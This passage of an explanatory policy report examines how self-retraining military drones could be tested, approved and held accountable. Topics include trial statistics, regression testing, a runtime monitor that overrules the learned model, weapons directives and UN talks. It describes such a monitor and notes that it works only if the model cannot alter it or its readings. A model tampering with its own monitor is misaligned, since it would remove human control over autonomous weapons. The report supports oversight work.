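| 99.9% | 0 | 2,995 | 3.6 seconds |

These times assume that engineers run one trial after another and need no time to write the update. With ten test benches, each of the 299 trials could last about six minutes. But Vedula and colleagues want responses to the most advanced threats within seconds to minutes. If an update had to be ready in one minute, trials run one after another could last only a fifth of a second each, and only a computer simulation could run that fast. In an emergency, a commander may have to accept fewer trials, a decision to which the Air Force's Mission Data Risk Matrix applies.

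The trials also have to be independent. Playing one recording to the drone 299 times is closer to one trial than to 299. A simulator can produce 299 different encounters, but they will all share the simulator's errors.

If the drone fails trial 200, fixing the fault creates a new version, so the engineers have to restart the count from zero. Frequent updates also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If engineers test 20 versions in a row, each slightly below 99% reliable, each has almost a 5% chance of passing, and there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

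### When earlier evidence still counts

Engineers can reuse old test results if they can show that a change does not affect what those tests measured. If they add one entry to the mission data file, the program that reads it stays the same, and most tests of the program remain valid. They still have to check that the new entry is correct and that it doesn't match signals belonging to older entries.

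A new setting may need little extra testing if it lies within a range the engineers have already tested. But retraining can change the model's output for any signal. The old results may give engineers some reason to expect the new model to work, but they can't count the old model's successes towards the 299 that the new one needs.

Vedula and colleagues recommend building the software from small, separately packaged programs so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. This makes it easier to reuse test evidence, but the programs can still affect each other. For example, if a new recognition model takes twice as long to run, it may delay the route planner on the same processor.

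Test results can also go out of date when the drone hasn't changed. If the opponent builds a new jammer, results against the old one may no longer show how well the drone will perform.

Engineers could test a self-retraining drone's learning process instead of a single model. They would run the process on 299 different simulated campaigns and test every model it produced. If all of them met the standard, the engineers could be 95% confident that at least 99% of the models it produces in similar campaigns would too. But if each model needed 299 trials of its own, the full test would take 89,401 trials. The result also wouldn't cover a campaign unlike the simulated ones, which an opponent could create.

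### From old recordings to live jammers

The least expensive check is usually a regression test, in which engineers run the new version on an archive of old threats to see whether it has lost any abilities. An average score can hide a serious loss. If only ten of the archive's 1,000 recordings are of one rare radar, a model that can no longer identify that radar may score only one percentage point lower. Engineers can set a separate pass mark for each threat, but even ten correct answers out of ten would show only that the model is at least about 74% reliable on that radar, with 95% confidence.

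Replaying recent mission records is a good way to test recognition, because the recorded signal stays the same whatever label the new model gives it. Replay tests countermeasures poorly because the recorded jammer cannot react to the drone. If the new model changes channel, the drone may appear to escape a jammer that would have followed it in real life.

L3Harris and Shield AI used hardware-in-the-loop testing before their July 2026 flight. In this kind of test, a signal generator feeds the drone's real receiver and can simulate a jammer that changes its signal in response to what the drone does. The test can reveal slow software or an overheating processor, but the simulated jammer reacts as its designers think a real one would.

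Flight trials against live emitters test a system with real antennas, terrain and weather, but they are slow. A test range also has a limited variety of terrain and jammers, so good results there may not hold elsewhere.

Engineers can test a new model during ordinary missions by running it beside the old one. Both models receive the same signals, but only the old one controls the drone. If the models label 40 of 1,000 signals differently, analysts can focus on those 40 to find out which model was right. They will miss any signals that both models mislabel in the same way.

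A silent test, in which the new model runs alongside the old one without controlling the drone, can't show whether the new model's countermeasures work, because the drone never uses them. The drone also follows the old model's route, so the new model isn't tested against emitters along the route it would have chosen. A small drone may also lack the processing power to run both models at once.

### A monitor that can overrule the model

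Runtime assurance is a way to use a learned part that engineers may not be able to test fully. They add a much simpler program, the monitor, which checks every action the learned part proposes. If the action is within approved limits, the drone carries it out. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it and switches to a response that engineers have tested, such as turning off the transmitter or flying home.

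The monitor's main advantage is that it doesn't learn. Engineers can test it thoroughly once and keep relying on those tests while the model changes, as long as the model can't alter the monitor or its readings.

The monitor has to act before the drone crosses a limit. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and needs five seconds to turn around. In that time, it will travel up to 150 metres towards the boundary of its approved area. If its position estimate could also be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor should trigger the turn at least 200 metres inside the boundary.

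| Limit | What the monitor checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The strength of the drone's transmission | A receiver very close to the drone may still lose its signal |
| Frequency | The band the model wants to use | A friendly unit may have moved into that band |
| Place | The drone's position | A spoofer may have shifted the position, and the signal travels beyond the boundary |
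| Time | How long the drone has been transmitting | Several drones may transmit in turn and block a channel for much longer |

These limits cannot guarantee that a countermeasure works. The model might misclassify a new jammer as an old one and switch the drone to a channel that the new jammer also blocks. The monitor would not intervene, because the power, frequency, place and time would all be within the limits, but the drone would still lose its link.

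The fallback can also be dangerous. Turning off a jammer protects an airliner's navigation, but it may expose the drone to the radar it was jamming. If the monitor often overrides the model, the drone will spend much of its mission using the fallback, and the model may be of little use.

### Lockheed Martin's account of Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for warships, combines radar with control of a ship's weapons. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claims it can update Aegis quickly without certifying the whole system again. The company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) says that learning from a mission used to take weeks or months because it required a software update with extensive testing and certification. Lockheed Martin has now added machine learning to the certified software and says the process takes days or even hours.

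Lockheed Martin also says that Aegis "learns from every mission", but in the process it describes, the Navy downloads mission records and specialists at the company's AI centre analyse them with the help of algorithms. The specialists then update the files that hold the weights, for example to help the radar tell real threats from other objects. This is level 1 on the scale of self-updating, because people produce the update away from the ship.

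An update changes the system's behaviour even if the certified software stays the same. If new weights change which objects the radar classifies as threats, earlier tests can't show that the new classifications are right. Lockheed Martin says it has automated its testing and uses decades of performance data, which is a sensible way to do regression tests. But the company does not give error rates, list the tests or explain who accepts each new set of weights.

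Lockheed Martin and the Navy are working on moving the data processing onto the ship, which the company says could bring learning close to real time. If the ship also retrained and installed the weights without people reviewing them, Aegis would reach level 5, and there would be very little time for tests.

### Can people approve the changes in advance?

Medical software raises a similar problem. A program that looks for tumours in scans might improve if its manufacturer retrained it on new images, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only the old version. The manufacturer can therefore submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

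The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

A similar plan for the reconnaissance drone might allow it to add new jammers to its recognition model but not invent new ways to jam them. Each new model would have to pass a regression test on recordings that engineers had never used for training. The plan could also require a silent test and set the number of mistakes at which the drone must return to the previous model.

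This would be a good way to organise approval, but a test result means less when there is an opponent. If the medical program finds 95% of tumours in scans that closely resemble those of future patients, it should find about 95% in hospitals too, because tumours don't change to avoid detection. New scanners or different patients may still lower the figure.

Suppose the drone recognises 95% of the signals in its test, and the 5% it misses share one unusual feature. An opponent who discovers this can add the feature to every signal. The drone might recognise almost none of them, although its model still scores 95% on the test. The opponent could also cause the drone to learn something false that the test doesn't cover.

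The comparison works better for changes that have little to do with the opponent, such as correcting for a receiver's temperature or learning what the fleet's own radios normally look like. Advance approval for changes that respond to new threats should probably expire after a fixed period, or as soon as field results get worse. Engineers would also need to keep adding new kinds of attack to the test.

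### Where can companies test against realistic jamming?

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, held a four-day trial near Fort Wainwright in Alaska, where five companies tested drones and radios under jamming. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes the drones as small, long-range attack drones. According to Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. The drones at first struggled to stay on their targets and routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than the organisers had expected.

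The DIU had started looking for a site the previous summer. Its first choice was Ukraine, but getting official approval proved unrealistic, and other countries had restrictions similar to those in the United States. Alaska was remote enough that jamming would affect few other people, and its long June days left plenty of time to fly.

The jammers had less effect on the drones' control links than the DIU had hoped, because much of the Army unit's equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan. Results improved when the unit concentrated on satellite navigation instead. A drone that passed such a test would have shown only that it could cope with old jammers, and a commander would want to know much more than that before sending it to Ukraine.

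Interfering with satellite navigation or communications also requires permission under the rules of the Pentagon and the two civilian agencies that regulate aviation and communications. Defense One (2026) explains that the military can test these effects only in very specific circumstances, because they can disrupt aircraft guidance and mobile phones. Even two recent counter-drone exercises, in Indiana and Germany, did not include such interference. Participants and observers of such events also said that planners often do not make full use of data from one event when preparing others.

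In summer 2025 the DIU set up a Range Strike Group to find new sites and suggest simpler rules. On 7 August 2026 the Army announced that it was opening four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco to private companies, which do not need an existing government contract to use them. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) does not mention the DIU's group, so it is unclear whether the group influenced the decision.

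The Army also planned an event at Camp Grayling in Michigan for the week of 13 September, with jamming like that in Ukraine, and expected to repeat it every quarter. Public reports of the event are hard to find. If it is repeated, it will help companies find faults more than it will help them prove reliability. A company that flew 20 trials a day for five days would need three events to complete 299 trials, and would almost certainly change its software between events.

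MeriTalk's *Army Expands Drone Testing Initiative to Indiana National Guard Sites* reports that the Army added two sites to the scheme on 28 October, including Camp Atterbury, where one of the exercises without jamming had taken place. Companies can request a place and date, but the Army does not guarantee either. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that more than ten companies tested ground vehicles with counter-drone equipment in Morocco, in what the Army called a contested electronic warfare environment.

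More testing also affects people who live near the ranges. Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026) describes plans for soldiers to test drones from 17 companies between 7 and 22 November, as part of a programme to buy more than 200,000 cheap drones by 2027. The tests were due to close about 34 square miles during the deer-hunting season, including a spot where one family had camped every year since 1930. Local officials expected the closure to hurt businesses.

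### Guidance and the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon divides most weapons testing into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they are still building a system. In operational testing, ordinary military users try it in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual takes part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which has its own rule about retesting.

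The Department of Defense has published a guidebook for developmental testing, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and added one for autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, and the Pentagon's test policy and guidance are still evolving in response to AI.

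CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, recommends revising the measures of success during testing, because a good technical score may not lead to good results in the field. For a drone, completing its mission matters more than the share of jammers it labels correctly. CNAS also wants safety rules for tests to account for the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew, which could make it easier to run more trials.

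In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover a system's whole life, not only testing, and put into practice the ministry's principle that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable.

The Pentagon manual came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. It oversees operational testing by the armed forces and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office and said they would save more than $300 million a year.

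Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office has since recovered slightly. A table from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists posts totaling 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The table may leave out some posts, however, because its figures for May 2025 total only 89.

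The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts may not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had ended or merged. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff each had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they knew little about. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was among the fields in which the office lacked expertise. Staff told GAO that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems.

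Fast-moving programmes may get even less scrutiny. In a letter published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both critics of the cuts, cite GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 rapid prototyping and fielding efforts were on the office's list in February 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A drone that learns could well reach the armed forces through such a programme.

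DOT&E's report for 2025 listed electronic warfare and uncrewed systems among the areas that need better test resources. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its public annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the demands from Congress for an explanation. Without such reports, outsiders will find it harder to check a manufacturer's claim that its system gets better with every mission.

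## Who approves and answers for the changes?

The more harm an update to a drone's electronic warfare system could do, the stricter its approval should be. If an update makes the drone choose a poor radio channel, its owner may lose the drone. If it makes the drone jam the wrong transmitter, other people may lose their communications or navigation. If it changes whether the drone or another weapon fires, or what it hits, people may die. But one recognition model can feed all of these decisions, so it is hard to approve a change for one purpose only.

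### How a new label can create a new target

Suppose the reconnaissance drone sends its emitter reports to an armed drone. A commander has approved a rule under which the armed drone attacks any emitter in the area that the recognition model scores as at least 80% likely to be an air-defence radar. A weather radar near a town has always scored 30%. The reconnaissance drone then retrains its model to recognise a new air-defence radar whose pulses resemble the weather radar's. The weather radar now scores 85%, and the armed drone attacks it.

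The recognition model had changed, but the targeting software, the 80% rule and the commander's approval had not. The engineers responsible for the armed drone might not know about the change, and testing the targeting software alone would reveal no fault.

Some weapons already choose targets by the radio signals those targets emit. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, searches for radars and dives into them, so its targeting consists mostly of recognising their signals.

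Armed forces could reduce the risk by giving the targeting software its own copy of the recognition model and freezing that copy until people approve a new one. The reconnaissance drone could still learn to avoid the new radar straight away. The armed drone would be slower to attack it, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for jamming

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from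 a person.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon can waive either or both reviews for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, but it cannot waive the legal review.

Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment don't need the senior review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the earlier version, gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. A drone that autonomously selects which radars to jam could therefore be exempt, though it would still have to meet the rules on design and testing.

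| What the software decides | Does the directive apply? | Senior review | New tests after a learned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an unarmed drone protects its own radio link | Generally not | No | Not under this directive |
| Which equipment an autonomous jammer attacks | Yes, if the jammer counts as a weapon | Exempt | Yes |
| What an autonomous weapon attacks with lethal force | Yes | Yes, except for some defensive weapons | Yes |

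The exemption depends on the type of force, not on its consequences. Radio waves from a jammer don't normally injure anyone, but a drone that loses its navigation because of them may crash into a block of flats.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a summary for US lawmakers, a weapon must be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Testers have to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Read strictly, this rule would require new tests every time a level 5 weapon retrained itself. But an engineer might argue that new weights do not create a new operating state if the weapon's modes stay the same.

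An approved weapon may also need another senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. The 2023 version of the directive added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources used. Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive, connects this requirement to the spread of deep learning since 2012.

The policy may soon change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also places the deadline in early September, but no revised text seems to have become public by late November. Meanwhile, a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

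The update would need to address a problem raised in an article in Just Security, an online law journal. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A new setting or order could remove the human decision from such a weapon without any learning or new hardware.

### Does a learned change need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, for instance, whether troops can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects.

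The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that every state needs to review new weapons, because a state cannot otherwise be sure it is obeying the rules that do bind it. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn how a state reached its decision, or whether it did a review.

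Article 36 contains no rule about updates. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews calls for another review when a modification alters a weapon's function, and it covers non-lethal weapons and weapons used against equipment. Adding one more radar to a drone's library would probably not require a review. A drone that used to jam only radars would probably need one if it learned to jam satellite navigation, because the jamming could now affect civilians over a wide area.

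Lawyers can disagree about changes between these extremes. Some could argue that the reviewers approved the learning process and its limits, so a change within those limits does not create a new weapon. Others could argue that the reviewers approved a weapon with specific behaviour, so their approval lapses when that behaviour changes. Approving the process is reasonable for a drone that learns which of five channels to use, because reviewers can examine every choice it could make. It is much harder to defend for a model whose new weights could give almost any label to any signal.

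The time a review takes also affects this dispute. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment, some of which works by jamming. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the Pentagon should complete legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A weapon that retrained in flight could not wait even that long, so a state that required a new review for every learned change would in effect forbid retraining during a mission.

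### What the 2026 UN talks decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty. In a working paper, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting others to attacking objects that are military by nature. An air-defence radar would qualify, but a phone mast used by an army would not, so an autonomous weapon could not attack the mast even if it was carrying military messages. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which might rule out weapons that retrain themselves in the field.

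By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting the negotiations. Supporters generally argue that existing law forbids certain results, such as indiscriminate attacks, but does not specify how much control people must keep over a weapon.

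States that consider existing law sufficient reply that its rules apply to any weapon, however it works. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's representative insists that the experts' references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. The representative also describes self-protection and navigation as autonomous functions that operate within limits a person has already authorised. That description would fit most of what the reconnaissance drone does at levels 3 and 4.

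A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. One draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included a measure to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

This limit would be useful, but it might not have protected the weather radar. The armed drone's written instructions to attack air-defence radars stayed the same. Retraining changed only which emitters the model classified as air-defence radars. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the recognition model as well as the mission's stated limits.

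The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned at an earlier session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States then insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, says the two countries also secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI.

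On 21 November, the CCW's review conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

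The talks on lethal weapons have produced no new obligation so far. Even a strong agreement might not cover a drone that only jams equipment.

### Who can install or block an update?

The local commander who decides whether to load a new mission data file knows how urgent the threat is but usually has to trust the engineers about what the file will do.

Spectrum managers decide which frequencies friendly forces can use and which ones jammers must avoid. US forces keep a list of restricted frequencies in three categories. "Taboo" frequencies are so important that nobody may deliberately jam them, "protected" ones carry friendly communications during an operation, and "guarded" ones are enemy frequencies that intelligence staff are listening to. A drone that learned to jam enemy radio traffic might therefore cut off its own side's source of information, and its mission records would show this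 as a success.

Getting permission to use a frequency can delay new equipment. Hegseth's memo orders a review of how units request spectrum for counter-drone equipment. It also orders support for Project Spectrum Strike, software that automates the coordination and approval of federal radio use.

Test authorities can report that an update is unreliable, but commanders and programme managers generally decide what to do about the warning. The Pentagon's test office has had fewer staff to make such reports since the 2025 cuts.

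Hegseth's counter-drone memo is meant to keep safety staff from repeating work. A military service that has already reviewed the safety of a system in a particular configuration and role can review it again only if a material change has added a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the memo's terms from the Pentagon's announcement. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

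This is sensible for a jammer with fixed software. With a learning system, somebody has to decide whether new weights count as a new configuration, and whether the change is material. A manufacturer that wants to deliver quickly has a reason to call the change minor.

### The F-35 and dependence on a US base

An ally can own an aircraft without fully controlling its updates, as with the F-35 fighter. Most foreign users get their mission data files from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, home of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing. Britain and Australia share a reprogramming laboratory on the base, and Norway and Italy share another, so some allies help with the work, but on American soil. Israel is the main exception because it negotiated the right to add its own electronic warfare equipment and software.

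If the United States stopped sending files, the jets would still fly, but their libraries would gradually go out of date as opponents changed their radars, and pilots would have to trust the libraries less. Allies have some reason to consider this, since Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

There are good arguments for keeping the work in one place. The United States collects far more data on foreign radars than most of its allies do, and a laboratory with the right equipment and cleared staff is expensive. Aircraft that fly together should also use the same name for the same emitter. With fewer copies of the files, an opponent has fewer chances to steal one.

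National control would let each country set its own priorities. Norway may care most about Russian radars in the Arctic, while Australia is more concerned with the Pacific. A central laboratory can also become a bottleneck. If it needs five working days to adapt a file for each country, and 12 countries need one after the same change, the last will wait 60 working days, and the country that owns the laboratory is unlikely to be last.

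A country could reasonably accept a shared library but insist on being able to add urgent entries itself. It would need the file format, the programming tools and a way to test the result. This arrangement would give it less than full independence but would be much cheaper. Buyers of foreign drones could ask for the same terms before they sign the contract, when they have the most bargaining power.

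A country that uses a foreign file takes on responsibility for it. If an error in a US-made file led a Norwegian pilot to attack the wrong radar, Norway would still have to answer for the attack, even if nobody in Norway could have found the error.

### Rights to the code and the recordings

In 2009, the F-35 programme said it would not give the jet's source code to any foreign partner. With it, an ally could check how the aircraft uses a mission data file and fix faults in the software. The United States had reason to refuse because the code could reveal weaknesses in its own jets.

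A government that pays for a system may have limited rights to its software. Under US procurement rules, the government generally gets unlimited rights in software it funded entirely, and can use jointly funded software for government purposes. It gets much narrower rights in software a company developed at its own expense. These rights help little if the contract never required the company to deliver the code. The programmers of the Angry Kitten jamming pod could make changes overnight partly because the government owned the software.

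If an army has the code for a learning system but the manufacturer keeps the training recordings and their labels, the army can read the program but cannot retrain the model properly or find out where it learned a mistake. A contract should cover the weights, training data, training software and test results as well as the code.

Sharing the army's mission records helps the manufacturer improve its product, but the records may reveal where drones flew, which signals they failed to detect, and how friendly radios behave. To limit this risk, Ukraine lets outside developers train models on its combat data without direct access to sensitive information. This makes it harder for the developers to check whether the data is labelled correctly.

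A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 bars developers from putting non-public information into generative AI tools unless the tools run on the department's systems and have its approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This restricts one way the department's data could leak.

### Records that let someone trace a mistake

If the armed drone hit the weather radar, investigators would need to reconstruct how the radar's score rose from 30% to 85% and identify who could have prevented it.

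| Record | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| Versions of the program, mission data file and model | Whether the drones were running what the commander had approved |
| Training recordings and labels | Which examples taught the model to confuse the two radars |
| Name of the approver, and the test results they saw | Whether that person knew about the risk |
| Limits in force during the flight | Whether the rules were too loose or a drone broke them |
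| Signals, scores and actions in flight | What each drone detected, sent and did, and when |

The Pentagon's software instruction requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. But the instruction is about AI that helps programmers write code. A drone that changes its own weights in flight has no programmer to record the change, so the drone would have to record it automatically.

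Storage should not be an obstacle to keeping these records. If a drone logs 200 bytes about its decisions every second, a two-hour flight produces about 1.4 megabytes. Saving a 6.6-megabyte model after each of 20 retrainings would add 132 megabytes. All of this would fit easily on a small memory card. Raw recordings take much more space, but the drone could keep only the ones it trained on.

The records must also be hard to falsify. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If the drone sends its latest hash to the ground every few minutes, nobody can later rewrite the whole chain without creating a mismatch with the hashes stored there. The drone should also encrypt its records so that an opponent who captures it cannot learn from them.

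Legal responsibility depends on more than good records. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, no matter who wrote the update. A commander is usually guilty of a crime only if they intended the unlawful attack, or if they failed to stop one that they knew or should have known subordinates would commit. If the model changed ten minutes before the strike and nobody told the commander, a prosecutor would have a weak case.

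In the United States, manufacturers also have some protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how a court would apply this test to behaviour that a drone learned after delivery, which no specification described. Without records of who approved what, the commander, the engineers and the manufacturer could each plausibly blame the others.

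### Is approval by people too slow?

The revised US targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April 2026, argues that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

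The argument about speed is strong for self-protection, because a drone that has to find a clear channel within seconds cannot wait for a person and may have no working link to request approval. Reviewing every change would also take a lot of staff time. If 100 drones each make five changes on a flight, and each change takes ten minutes to review, the reviews will take about 83 hours. Staff under that pressure would probably start to approve changes without reading them.

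The argument for letting drones update themselves without human approval is weaker for lethal force. If only 2% of the 500 changes could affect targeting, a person could review those ten in 100 minutes, at ten minutes each, while the drones went on changing channels and avoiding new radars. An army seldom needs to add a new type of target to an autonomous weapon within seconds, because a person can still order an attack on a particular emitter. The best case for an exception is defence against incoming missiles, where a delay of seconds could lead to deaths.

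Jamming needs an intermediate rule. People could approve the frequencies, power and area in advance, let the drone choose within those limits, and require a new decision before it jams a kind of receiver they had not considered. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of using a system, and allows temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Temporary approval would suit a learning jammer, provided the approval does expire.

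Advance approval also depends on someone checking what the system does afterwards. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts by February.
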